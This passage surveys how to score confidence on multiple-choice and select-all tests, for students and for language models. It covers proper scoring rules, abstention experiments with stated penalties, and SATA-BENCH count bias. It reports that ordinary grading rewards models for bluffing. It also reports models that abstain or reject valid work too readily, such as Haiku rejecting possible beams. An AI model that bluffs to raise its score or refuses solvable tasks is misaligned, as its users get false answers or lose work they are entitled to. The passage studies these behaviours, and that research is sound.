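### Confidence in school and university tests

Educational testers asked students for probabilities long before anyone tested language models. In 1965 the statistician Bruno de Finetti argued for this practice, writing that "Partial knowledge exists. To detect it is necessary and feasible" (quoted in *Objective Assessment of Subjectivity*, 2004). Shuford, Albert and Massengill then described how to construct any number of scoring systems under which students at every level of knowledge do best by stating their honest probabilities.

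Later rules tried to get some of the same information from ordinary ticks. Frandsen and Schwartzbach (2006), in *A singular choice for multiple choice*, considered questions with exactly one right option on which students may tick several to show that they are undecided. This isn't a select-all item, because every additional tick is a hedge. If a student ticks a of k options, the score is

log(k/a) if the right option is among them, and −(a/(k − a)) × log(k/a) if it is not.

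Ticking all the options or none scores zero. If there are four options and ticking only the right one earns 1 point, ticking two earns 0.5 points if one of them is right and loses 0.5 points if neither is.

Frandsen and Schwartzbach derived this formula from five conditions they considered self-evident. Larsen's *Multiple Choice Grading* (2016) illustrates the most important one with a three-option question about an infinite sum and a yes-or-no question about whether 42 is prime. A single question with all six combinations of answers as options tests the same knowledge, so a right answer to it should earn as much as right answers to both. The formula has to use a logarithm because the numbers of options multiply while the scores add. Another condition is that blind guessing earns zero on average, which determines the penalties.

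Danvy used the rule for a decade in a first-year computer science course at Aarhus University. In *Singular Choices for Multiple Choice*, Danvy and Rasmussen (2016) question whether the conditions are self-evident. They argue that ticking every option tells the examiner something different from ticking none, so the two need not earn the same score. Changing the condition that they do produces a different formula. Danvy and Rasmussen also find it hard to fit questions with several right options into the scheme. They suggest repeating the question so that each copy has only one right option, though this may confuse students.

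Another way is to treat every option of a select-all item as a separate true-or-false question. With k = 2, the formula gives 1 point for a right judgement, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, which is negative marking with a penalty of 1. As the previous section showed, leaving a blank under that penalty is never better than giving the likelier judgement. The rule therefore no longer rewards admitting doubt, although select-all items need it to.

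Confidence-based marking, which the physiologist Gardner-Medwin introduced at University College London (UCL) in 1994, keeps such a reward. Students give an answer and a confidence level:

| Confidence level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Expected mark at belief p | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | below 2/3 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | between 2/3 and 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | above 0.8 |

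The break-even points are p = 2/3, above which level 2 has a higher expected mark than level 1 (4p − 2 > p), and p = 0.8, above which level 3 has a higher expected mark than level 2 (9p − 6 > 4p − 2). Students never gain on average by misrepresenting their confidence.

This depends on the exact penalties. Gardner-Medwin's *Confidence-Based Marking* describes a similar-looking scheme with penalties of 1, 2 and 3. Its expected mark is the confidence level times 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is right, so students should choose level 3 whenever they are more than 50% sure and otherwise leave the question blank. Students who followed advice to use the lower levels when unsure would score lower than classmates who never used them.

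The scheme suits a true-or-false judgement on a single option. For the dog item, the test-taker should choose level 3 for chocolate and rice, level 2 for grapes and level 1 for "macadamia nuts are harmless". Carrots, at exactly 0.8, are a tie between levels 2 and 3. The expected total is 6.75 out of 15. A single confidence level for the whole selection would give much less information. The most probable key has a probability of only 0.249, so the test-taker should choose level 1, as should anyone less than two-thirds sure of the complete answer. *Using certainty-based marking*, part of the documentation for the learning platform Moodle, advises against the scheme for questions with several responses because the software accepts only one level per question.

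On a true-or-false option, confidence-based marking tests beliefs at five probabilities: 0.2, 1/3, 0.5, 2/3 and 0.8. The marks give these points relative weights of 5, 3, 2, 3 and 5. The scheme therefore resembles the logarithmic score more than the Brier score. Gardner-Medwin chose the marks to approximate a measure of knowledge from information theory.

Results from students are encouraging. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical exams at UCL, each with 250–300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently an exam's questions reflect the same ability, was 92.4% for confidence-based scores and 88.7% for the number of right answers. Confidence-based scores on half of the questions also predicted the number of right answers on the other half slightly better than the number of right answers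 did. Some of the improvement may depend on an adjustment, averaging 1.2%, that the analysis first made to the marks of students who had misjudged their confidence.

The UCL data are also relevant to the concern that penalties disadvantage cautious people. Students were more cautious in exams than in practice tests, but Gardner-Medwin found no significant difference between men and women in either setting. These students had practised extensively and seen how often they were right at each level, whereas a language model usually gets no such practice or feedback.

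### TruthfulQA's score for several true answers

Some tests of language models use probabilities but score them with improper rules. TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans designed to test whether models repeat common misconceptions, has a multiple-choice version with several true answers per question. To compute its score, often called MC2, the tester takes the probability the model gives to the text of each answer, scales these probabilities to add up to 1, and sums those of the true answers.

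If the dog item used this rule, a test-taker would divide one unit of probability among five foods, and the expected score would be each food's share times the belief that it is poisonous, summed over the foods. That sum is highest when the whole unit goes to the option with the highest belief:

| How the test-taker divides the probability | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Equally among the five foods | 0.47 |
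| In proportion to the beliefs | 0.66 |
| In proportion to the squares of the beliefs | 0.75 |
| All on chocolate | 0.90 |

The best report thus reveals only which food the test-taker is surest about. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model knows about grapes, because the model could have put all its probability on chocolate.

The incentive can affect results even though models don't normally adjust their token probabilities to suit this score. If a developer makes the model's distribution sharper without changing the order of the options, as in the third row of the table, the expected score rises by about 0.09. In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that two models can rank the options identically but differ greatly in sharpness, which they attribute to calibration rather than knowledge. They therefore estimate sharpness separately from ability in their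 statistical analysis of 189 models, whereas MC2 mixes the two. A tester can avoid the problem by getting a separate probability for each answer and applying the Brier score.

### Where a model's probabilities come from

To score a language model this way, a tester has to extract probabilities from it, and different ways of extracting them can give very different numbers for the same question.

When a model generates text, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Fei and colleagues read the probabilities of the option letters at the first position of the answer. This takes little compute, but some providers reveal only the 20 most likely tokens, so the team gave any missing option a probability of zero. The team also switched off written reasoning, so the probabilities reflect the model's preference without it. If the options are phrases instead of letters, several may begin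 with the same token. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) handles this by arranging the labels' tokens in a tree and calculating the probabilities along each branch.

Next-token probabilities have a more basic flaw for select-all items, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1. A model that is certain about chocolate, grapes and macadamia nuts therefore can't give all three letters a probability near 1. In practice, the split is seldom even. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (2025) found that the top label usually had a probability near 1 at each step, while others were close to 0 even if the model went on to name them. The paper concludes that these distributions don't reflect the model's confidence in each label. A tester who treated them as confidence scores would wrongly conclude that the model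 had ruled out options that it later selected.

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a probability for each option. The prompt should explain that the probabilities need not add up to 100%, since many of the questions models are given have one right answer. *Check The Scoreboard* asked for probabilities in that single-answer form and scored them with the Brier score. It also tried confidence-based marking. Under that rule, all the models stated high confidence on the two easier tests but not on the hardest, so their stated confidence varied with difficulty. A later section covers how these rules changed the models' ranking.

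A tester can also ask the same question many times and treat the share of responses that give an answer as the model's confidence in it. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, show that this method can understate confidence when several answers are correct. Asked to name an over-the-counter drug for a headache, a model might answer acetaminophen 6 times out of 20, ibuprofen 12 times and something wrong twice. Acetaminophen would get a confidence of only 0.3, although it is a correct answer.

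On a select-all item, the tester can avoid this splitting by counting separately how often each option appears in the sampled selections. But that frequency may still differ from the model's belief. If a model gives grapes a probability of 0.7 and always selects every option above 0.5, it will select grapes every time, and the method will report 100%.

The remaining method is to ask a separate true-or-false question about each option and read the probability of the answer "True". The options no longer share a fixed total probability, so all five probabilities can be high or low, as a select-all item needs. This method requires one query per option and, like other methods that give separate probabilities, doesn't show how the options are linked.

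Wang and colleagues compared 15 ways of estimating confidence on 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers. The models had to name only one right answer. The table shows the results of four methods for Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model.

| Measure | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Average confidence: stated number | 94.8% | 92.3% |
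| Average confidence: probability of the generated text | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Average confidence: agreement between samples | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Average confidence: probability of "True" in a separate query | 79.2% | 75.4% |

The model was right more often when questions had more right answers, but its confidence fell under all four methods. Agreement between samples was close to the actual success rate on questions with one right answer, but 26 percentage points below it on questions with six. The effect was smaller in weaker models. Agreement fell by about 6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 15 for the 70B model, probably because the larger model can produce more of the right answers and gives different ones in different samples.

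The separate query was much less sensitive to the number of right answers, but it was overconfident by 31 points on questions with one right answer and by 14 points on those with six. Stated numbers were even worse. The paper's own method adds up the probabilities of several sampled answers, which helps when any one of them is acceptable. It would not help on a select-all item, where the tester needs a separate probability for each option.

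These averages are only a rough check of calibration, since a model could be overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others and the averages would still match. Wang and colleagues' main measure, AUROC, doesn't measure calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and it would stay the same if the model halved all its probabilities. The study also tested confidence in answers the model had produced itself, whereas a select-all item requires the model to judge options it might never have suggested. Testers should therefore measure calibration on their own items.

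### Calibration without knowledge

Calibration alone is a poor goal, because a model can achieve it by giving every option the base rate, the overall share of options that are right. Gneiting and Raftery note that weather forecasts that repeat the historical average are likewise calibrated "by construction, but often lack sharpness". They say a forecaster should make probabilities as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

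The Brier score rewards both qualities, and a tester can separate them. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) splits off the part of the score that comes from miscalibration. Let r be the actual share of right options among those that received a given report q. Then

Brier score = average of r(1 − r) + average of (q − r)².

The first term is low if the reported probabilities separate right options from wrong ones, regardless of which values the model gives each group. The second term measures miscalibration.

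In a hypothetical test, half of the options are right. One model assigns a probability of 0.95 to half of the options, of which 80% are right, and 0.05 to the other half, of which 20% are right, so it is overconfident. Another model assigns 0.5 to every option.

| Model | Average of r(1 − r) | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident but informed | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Base rate for every option | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

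A tester who looked only at calibration would prefer the second model, even though its probabilities don't distinguish correct options from incorrect ones. The first model's overconfidence is also easy to correct. With enough questions whose answers are known, a developer can learn to treat its 0.95 as 0.8 and its 0.05 as 0.2, which lowers the score to 0.16. No such conversion can help the second model, because it gives every option the same probability.

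A model that gives every option the base rate as its probability gets a Brier score of 0.25 if half of the options are right, but 0.19 on the malware questions discussed earlier, where about 26% are. A score of 0.19 is therefore better than the base-rate score on the first test but only equal to it on the second. Testers can correct for this with the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the base-rate score. If the dog-food test-taker's beliefs are calibrated over many similar items, the skill score is 1 − 0.16/0.25, or 0.36. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are technically not proper, because a test-taker can choose answers with the base-rate score in mind, but for the Brier version the gain from doing so becomes negligible on a long test.

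## Telling the model the scoring rule and checking whether it responds

Once a model has given probabilities for the options, a program can work out the best selection under any penalty. A simpler approach is to state the penalty in the prompt and let the model choose the options. This works only if the model takes into account both the penalty and its own confidence in each option. In several experiments, models' selections changed much more with the wording of the rule than with the size of the penalty.

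### The case for stated penalties

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary grading rewards bluffing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure can only raise its score. To illustrate bluffing, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

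A blind guess at a birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. The classic correction for guessing would deduct only 1/364 of a point for a wrong date, which is enough to cancel the expected gain from guessing.

Developers who choose between models by accuracy will favour those that guess. Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few specialised tests for false answers would change this, because the mainstream tests would still outnumber them. They want the mainstream tests to stop penalising models for admitting uncertainty. Their argument also applies to select-all items scored by exact match, since that is a form of right-or-wrong grading.

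The 2025 paper proposes a prompt that states both the penalty for a wrong answer and the confidence above which the model should answer, and these two numbers have to match. Moon points out that the paper's example combines a 75% threshold with a 2-point penalty. That penalty makes answering worthwhile above 67%, while a 75% threshold needs a 3-point penalty. Testers who copied the example would give the model two conflicting rules.

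For their experiment in *Nature* (2026), Kalai and colleagues used the equivalent rule from the first section, which gives credit for abstaining: a right answer earned 1 point and abstaining earned the threshold itself, such as 0.75. They tested four models, all since superseded, on the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA. The table converts the results, as Moon quotes them, to this scale:

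| Model | Score, threshold 0.75 | Score, threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Abstaining on every question | 0.75 | 0.90 |

All four models abstained more often at the higher threshold, so they responded to the rule. They would still have scored higher by never answering. For example, a model that abstained on half of the questions and scored 0.80 at the higher threshold would have been right on only 70% of the questions it answered.

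These scores don't show whether the models ignored part of the threshold or applied it correctly to beliefs that were too confident. To find out, a tester has to look at how individual decisions change with the threshold.

### Inviting abstention and raising the threshold

Moon tested 12 training snapshots of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Each snapshot answered 500 short factual questions under four conditions, which were no stated rule and the *Nature* rule at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Moon then repeated all four with this line added to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

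The table shows how often the models abstained. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 are larger open models from an additional, exploratory test.

| Model | Extra line | No rule | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 snapshots | no | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 snapshots | yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | no | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | yes | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
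| Qwen3-14B | no | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | no | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Someone who ran only the 0.75 prompt with the extra line would see models abstaining on about nine questions in ten and might conclude that they were following the threshold.

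Four models in the exploratory test, including Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the extra line, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 points. A lack of room for an increase might explain why a rate of 93% barely rose, but it doesn't explain the small increases in these four models.

Other changes of wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold fixed at 0.75 and no extra line, the 12 snapshots abstained on 24% of questions when Moon expressed the rule as point penalties, and on 35% and 10% under two paraphrases. Asking for short replies lowered the rate to 9%. With no threshold, the snapshots abstained on 55% of questions when told to say "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

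The abstention rate also depends on how the tester counts abstentions. Without the extra line, many replies contained neither an answer nor an explicit abstention. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted these as abstentions. A simpler program that searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" found almost no abstentions in the replies of OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3.

### Decisions that no fixed beliefs could justify

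Suppose a model declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 but answers it at 0.75. Under the rule, it should decline only if its confidence is below 0.5 and answer only if its confidence is above 0.75, so no single confidence level fits both decisions. This check works even if the model is badly overconfident, and it doesn't require the tester to know the right answer or the model's confidence.

Moon ran it on 1,000 questions at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99, without the extra line. On average, 13.5% of a snapshot's questions had at least one such reversal. The figure ranged from 1.4% for an early version of OLMo 2 to 40.1% for the final version of OLMo 3. Random variation can cause some reversals, and reading a higher threshold might itself change a model's confidence, so reversals don't prove that a model disregards the rule.

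Passing the check proves even less, because a model that abstains on every question never reverses a decision. With the extra line, reversals were rare, mainly because the models abstained on nearly every question at every threshold. That would make sense if they assigned almost all of their answers less than a 50% chance of being right.

Moon therefore used a program to decide which answers to give. It asked each model whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the result into a calibrated probability, and gave the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it answered 46% of the questions and was right on 71% of those. When the models decided for themselves, with the extra line, they had answered only 7%.

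The program's answer rate fell to 17% at a threshold of 0.75 and to 4% at 0.9, as the rule requires. Its score was clearly better than the models' own at 0.5, but not at 0.75. The program also depended on being calibrated on similar questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another set about less well-known subjects, it scored worse at 0.75 than it would have by abstaining on everything.

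### Connecting a belief with a penalty

To follow a stated penalty, a model has to find an answer, judge how likely it is to be right, and compare that likelihood with the break-even probability. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) investigated where this fails in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They gave older models, including GPT-4o, questions with four options and varied the points for right and wrong answers. In the most extreme case, a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never raise the score. The models still refused only 6–42% of a set of difficult science questions. When Wu and colleagues replaced the question with a pure gamble among four options, with the same points, the models refused 93–99% of the time.

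The models could apparently reason about the points when that was their only task. Wu and colleagues then used separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to refuse. With 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one, this raised the average score per science question from −3.47 to −1.31. Refusing everything would have scored 0, so the models were still answering too often. Listing the three steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement. When the penalty for errors was small, separate prompts lowered scores slightly because the models refused questions on which even a blind guess would gain points on average.

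Moon told the 12 snapshots how likely their answer was to be right, so they didn't have to estimate it themselves. For example, a model told 80% should give the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. Moon scored the response on a scale from 0, for ignoring the threshold, to 1, for following it exactly. The average was 0.04 when the prompt included a real question and the model's own answer, and 0.18 when it mentioned only an unspecified quiz question. A gradual response centred on the right thresholds would have scored about 0.22.

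Some models gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated probability, which makes the low scores harder to interpret. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but they were among the models that hardly responded to the threshold when deciding about their own answers.

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the right decision doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A model could answer a multiple-choice question itself or give up points to use an expert's answer. A right answer earned 1 point from either source. At the largest deduction, a model that consulted the expert would score at most −0.5, while answering alone would earn 0 or 1. Seven open models still consulted the expert, at rates from 21% to 94%.

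All seven models asked for help more often when they were less confident, but they often responded wrongly to the penalty for asking. Introducing a penalty of 0.1 points should have reduced requests by 10–16 percentage points. In four of the models, requests rose by 12–14 percentage points instead.

Part of the problem was arithmetic. The seven models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98% of the time, but when given probabilities and penalties, they chose the action with the higher expected score only 59–69% of the time. Supplying both expected scores raised this to between 83% and nearly 100%. When You and colleagues added a similar table of scores to ordinary questions, three models' answers became less accurate, by 6–36 percentage points. A tester who adds a complicated rule to a prompt should therefore check that it doesn't make the answers less accurate.

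In a study by You and colleagues, a program decided when to ask by comparing expected scores. Using the same answers, it earned 0.18–0.27 points more per question than models did when they made that decision themselves. The program did about as well when it was given only each model's overall accuracy instead of the model's confidence in each answer, so the gain came from applying the penalties correctly, and knowing which questions were hard added almost nothing.

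### Larger and newer models

Moon's main results come from short factual questions and models far smaller than today's frontier systems. Model size seems to matter. On 200 questions from a revised version of SimpleQA, none of the four final snapshots abstained detectably more at 0.9 than at 0.75, whereas the frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested did.

Larger models don't always respond to the stated rule, though. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, with stated penalties of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models abstained about as often at every penalty, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost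 no difference. But the prompts with and without this instruction both asked for the model's "best answer", which may have encouraged it to answer rather than abstain.

Overconfidence explains some of this. On the hard questions, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, but most of its answers were wrong. At 91% confidence, a model should answer at any penalty up to about 10, so only larger penalties can show whether it is ignoring the rule. When Wang and colleagues applied the break-even threshold to the models' stated confidence afterwards, every model's score on the hard questions improved for penalties of 10 or more, but all ten models would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question, because their stated confidence was too high.

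Moon summarises two other studies with mixed results. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that large models abstained more as an instructed confidence threshold rose, but not at the rate the threshold called for. At a threshold of 10%, GPT-4o should have abstained only when its confidence was below 10%, but it abstained on 47% of questions. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong and colleagues found that models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to the penalty for errors. The threshold in the *Nature* rule is also the reward for abstaining, yet raising it barely changed the behaviour of Moon's models. Moon suggests that both findings fit if models respond to whether abstaining earns anything, but much less to how much it earns.

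In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested more recent models on engineering problems, some of them impossible, such as a disk spinning faster than its burst speed. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 5 of 18 impossible disks and Claude Opus 5 rejected 9. When the prompt stated a scoring rule of 1 point for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for "cannot solve", both models rejected all 18 and accepted every possible disk. Only Opus 4.8's improvement remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 5.5 became too cautious and rejected 16 of 20 possible beams.

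Yang and Wang tried only one penalty, and their stated rule also reminded the models that they could decline. A reminder that didn't mention points might have worked as well, as Moon's extra line did. Even a newer model can make the right judgement in one prompt and fail to act on it in another. In a separate experiment, Opus 5 rejected all 40 impossible designs when Yang and Wang asked only whether they were feasible, but accepted 21 of them in one of the formats that asked for a full solution.

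In You and colleagues' wider comparison of 46 models from nine developers, 16 models clearly asked for help more than half of the time at the guaranteed-loss price, and another 12 clearly did so more than 5% of the time. For the remaining 18, the true rate could have been 5% or lower. A tester can't assume whether a model will follow a stated rule without checking that model.

### How to check the response on select-all items

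All of these experiments involved one decision per question, such as whether to answer or decline. None used select-all items, so they didn't test how well models apply a penalty to several options at once. Select-all items allow a more detailed check, because as the penalty rises, a model should drop options in order, starting with the one it considers least likely to be correct.

A prompt for the dog-food example could look like this:

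> Which of these foods can poison a dog? Any number of options may be right, including none.
>
> A. Dark chocolate
> B. Grapes
> C. Macadamia nuts
> D. Carrots
> E. Plain boiled rice
>
> Each right option you select earns 6 points. Each wrong option you select loses 18 points. Options you leave out earn 0 points. Your total can be negative.
>
> Aim for the highest expected score. Reply only with the letters you select, or with NONE.

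The tester changes only the 18-point penalty. Every version of the prompt lets the model reply NONE, so that option can't explain why answers differ between penalties. The reward is 6 points so that all the penalties below are whole numbers. The prompt says the total can be negative to rule out a floor at zero, because a floor would make some hedging worthwhile.

The next table uses the same example beliefs as before: 0.9 for chocolate, 0.7 for grapes, 0.45 for macadamia nuts, 0.2 for carrots and 0.1 for rice. It compares the answers of a model that follows the rule with those of two hypothetical models that fail to.

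| Points lost per wrong selection | Break-even probability | Follows the rule | Ignores the penalty | Selects fewer, in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A, B, C, D, E | A, B | A, B, C, D, E |
| 1 | 0.14 | A, B, C, D | A, B | B, C, D, E |
| 2 | 0.25 | A, B, C | A, B | C, D, E |
| 6 | 0.50 | A, B | A, B | D, E |
| 18 | 0.75 | A | A, B | E |
| 60 | 0.91 | NONE | A, B | NONE |

A tester who counted only the number of selected options would see no difference between the first and third models. One who looked only at the penalty of 6 would see none between the first and second. The full procedure therefore needs several runs on a set of questions that the model finds difficult:

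1. Run every penalty in a separate session, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
2. Run at least one version twice. The share of options that change between identical prompts shows how much variation to expect by chance.
3. In another session, without any scoring rule, ask for the probability that each option is right.

The first check is whether an option that the model drops at one penalty ever returns at a higher one. This applies Moon's test for impossible decisions to each option. With six penalties, there are 64 patterns in which an option can be selected or left out, and only seven contain no return. Random selections would therefore pass about 11% of the time for a single option and almost never for all five. But a model that ignores the penalty passes every time, so the tester must also check that the model selects fewer options as the penalty rises.

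How much the model's selections should shrink depends on the probabilities it assigns. If it gives 12% of all options a probability between 0.50 and 0.75, the share of options it selects should fall by 12 percentage points when the penalty rises from 6 to 18. If nearly all of its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, its selections should barely change, so the test reveals little and the tester needs harder questions.

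The stated probabilities can also be used to check whether the model drops options in the right order. When it drops two options at different penalties, the one dropped at the lower penalty should have the lower stated probability. A model that selects fewer options without considering its beliefs would get about half of these pairs right, while one that follows the rule would get all of them right, as long as its stated probabilities match the beliefs it acts on.

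The penalty at which a model stops selecting an option gives a range for its belief that the option is correct, even if it doesn't state a probability. If a model selects grapes at a penalty of 6 but not at 18, its belief should lie between 0.50 and 0.75. Over many questions, 50–75% of the options dropped at this step should be in the answer key. If only 30% are, the model is overconfident or is applying the penalty too weakly. Stated probabilities help to separate these explanations. A stated 0.65 suggests overconfidence, whereas a stated 0.30 suggests that the model had a good estimate and didn't use it.

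Two extreme scoring rules test whether the model responds to the rule at all. It should select everything when right selections earn 6 points and wrong ones lose nothing, and reply NONE when right selections earn nothing and wrong ones lose 6 points. If the model fails only at the intermediate penalties, the tester can add the five example probabilities to the prompt and ask for the best selection. If its answers then match the "follows the rule" column, the model can do the arithmetic, and its difficulty is in estimating or using its own probabilities.

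The tester can also state the break-even probability in the prompt: "Select an option only if you think it is more than 75% likely to be right." The model then doesn't have to calculate the threshold and has less room to interpret the rule, but the tester has to change the threshold whenever the penalty changes. A model that responds only to this version is following an instruction about confidence and may not respond to penalties in other forms.

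If the selections still don't change as they should, the tester can ask the model for the probability that each option is correct and have a program select every option above the break-even probability. As with Moon's external threshold, the program will always select fewer options as the penalty rises, but it will improve the score only if the probabilities are reasonably well calibrated on questions like those in the test.

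## Selecting too few or too many options

A model that selects chocolate and grapes but leaves out macadamia nuts may lack information about the nuts, or it may rate them as probably poisonous but select only options it rates as very likely to be correct. Exact match gives 0 in both cases, although the first model needs more knowledge and the second only needs a lower cut-off. The cut-off here is the probability above which a model actually selects an option, which may differ from the scoring rule's break-even probability.

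SATA-BENCH, which Xu and colleagues published in May 2025, measures how many options models select as well as how often they match the key.

### The questions and the prompt

The 1,604 items come from six older collections: reading passages, toxic web text, Reuters news, biomedical articles, EU laws and biotechnology news. Most were labelling tasks, in which people or software had already assigned several topics to a text. Xu's team used the assigned topics as right options and other topics as wrong ones. Each question has 3 to 15 options, and on average 3.6 of them are right. The team aimed for two to three options per right answer.

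The team removed questions with vague words such as "several" or "probably", and those that annotators found unclear. At least two experienced annotators then checked each answer key, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators could see answers from four language models, including Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5, which the benchmark also tests. They were told to solve the question first, but the models' answers may still have influenced some keys.

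The main prompt told models that there was "more than one correct answer", so a single letter could never be an exact match. It also asked them to think step by step before listing their letters. It didn't state a scoring rule.

OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score, 41.8%, compared with 40.5% for GPT-4.1. With 1,604 questions, each exact-match score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so o3's lead may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 scored higher on the Jaccard index, 75.2% to 73.9%, so its imperfect answers were probably closer to the answer key. Non-expert crowd workers, who could search the web, scored 17.9% on exact match and 45.0% on the Jaccard index.

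These are 2025 results, but newer tests of the same kind are still hard for models. On *MMDM*, a decision-making benchmark from November 2026, the best of five models got 36.9% of 523 select-all questions exactly right. All five did best at choosing tools, where a model can judge each option alone, and much worse at planning, where the options depend on each other.

### Count bias and selection bias

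Count bias is a tendency to select fewer or more options than the answer key contains. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, had some of the highest precision on SATA-BENCH, so most of the options it selected were right. But it selected about one option too few on average and matched the key on only 18% of items.

The average difference can hide errors that cancel out. On the toxicity questions, models selected only 0.05 options too few on average, but the average absolute difference from the right number was 1.28 options. A tester should therefore report both. On the biomedical questions, models selected 1.71 options too few on average. The crowd workers also selected too few, by 0.6 options, although they too knew that at least two were right.

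Selection bias is a preference for or against certain letters, regardless of what the options say. For every 100 times that Claude 3 Haiku wrongly left out option A, it wrongly selected A only 27 times. The next lowest figure for any letter was 48. To measure such preferences, Xu and colleagues compare the share of questions on which a letter is right, p, with the share on which the model selects it, q:

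selection probability divergence = Σ (1 − q/p) × ln(p/q), summed over the letters.

The result is zero if the two shares agree for every letter. A letter that is right on 40% of questions but selected on 20% adds 0.35. However, a model that selected each of the ten letters half as often as that letter is correct would score 3.5 without preferring any of them. The measure thus mixes selection bias with count bias. To measure selection bias alone, a tester can first scale all the q values by the same factor so that their total equals that of the p values.

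### What announcing the number shows

Xu's team raised the average exact match of three models from 33% to 54% by giving them the number of right options. The team concludes that models can often identify right options but not how many there are.

The gain alone doesn't prove a count bias, because the announcement would also help a test-taker who has none. Take the five beliefs from the dog-food example. Without the number, the best answer has a 0.249 chance of being exactly right. If the examiner announces the number, the test-taker can pick the most probable key of that size:

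| Number of right options | Best answer | Probability that it is the key |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 0.012 |
| 1 | {A} | 0.107 |
| 2 | {A, B} | 0.249 |
| 3 | {A, B, C} | 0.204 |
| 4 | {A, B, C, D} | 0.051 |
| 5 | all five | 0.006 |

Only one of these answer keys can be correct, so the chance of an exact match is the sum of their probabilities, 0.63. A perfectly calibrated test-taker would gain 38 percentage points, more than the models did.

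Telling the models the average number of correct options per question across the whole test, 3.63, lowered their scores. A model that selects about that many options every time will select too many when two are correct and too few when six are.

In another experiment, the team split each question into several single-answer ones. A question with three right and six wrong options became three questions, each with one right option and the same six wrong ones. The team counted the original question as correct only if the model got all of its parts right. Scores rose again, though by less than when the team told the model how many options were right. The model only had to rank each right option above all the wrong ones, so its ranking was often better than its selections suggested.

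*AbductionBench* (November 2026), a test of choosing between possible explanations, made the opposite change. When models could select several explanations instead of exactly one, all of them became less accurate. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B, 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 28 for the small Qwen3.5-2B. The paper suggests that small models lack a reliable confidence for each option and can only compare options with one another. Part of the loss would be expected in any model, though, because the single-choice format also tells it how many options to select.

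### Habit or caution?

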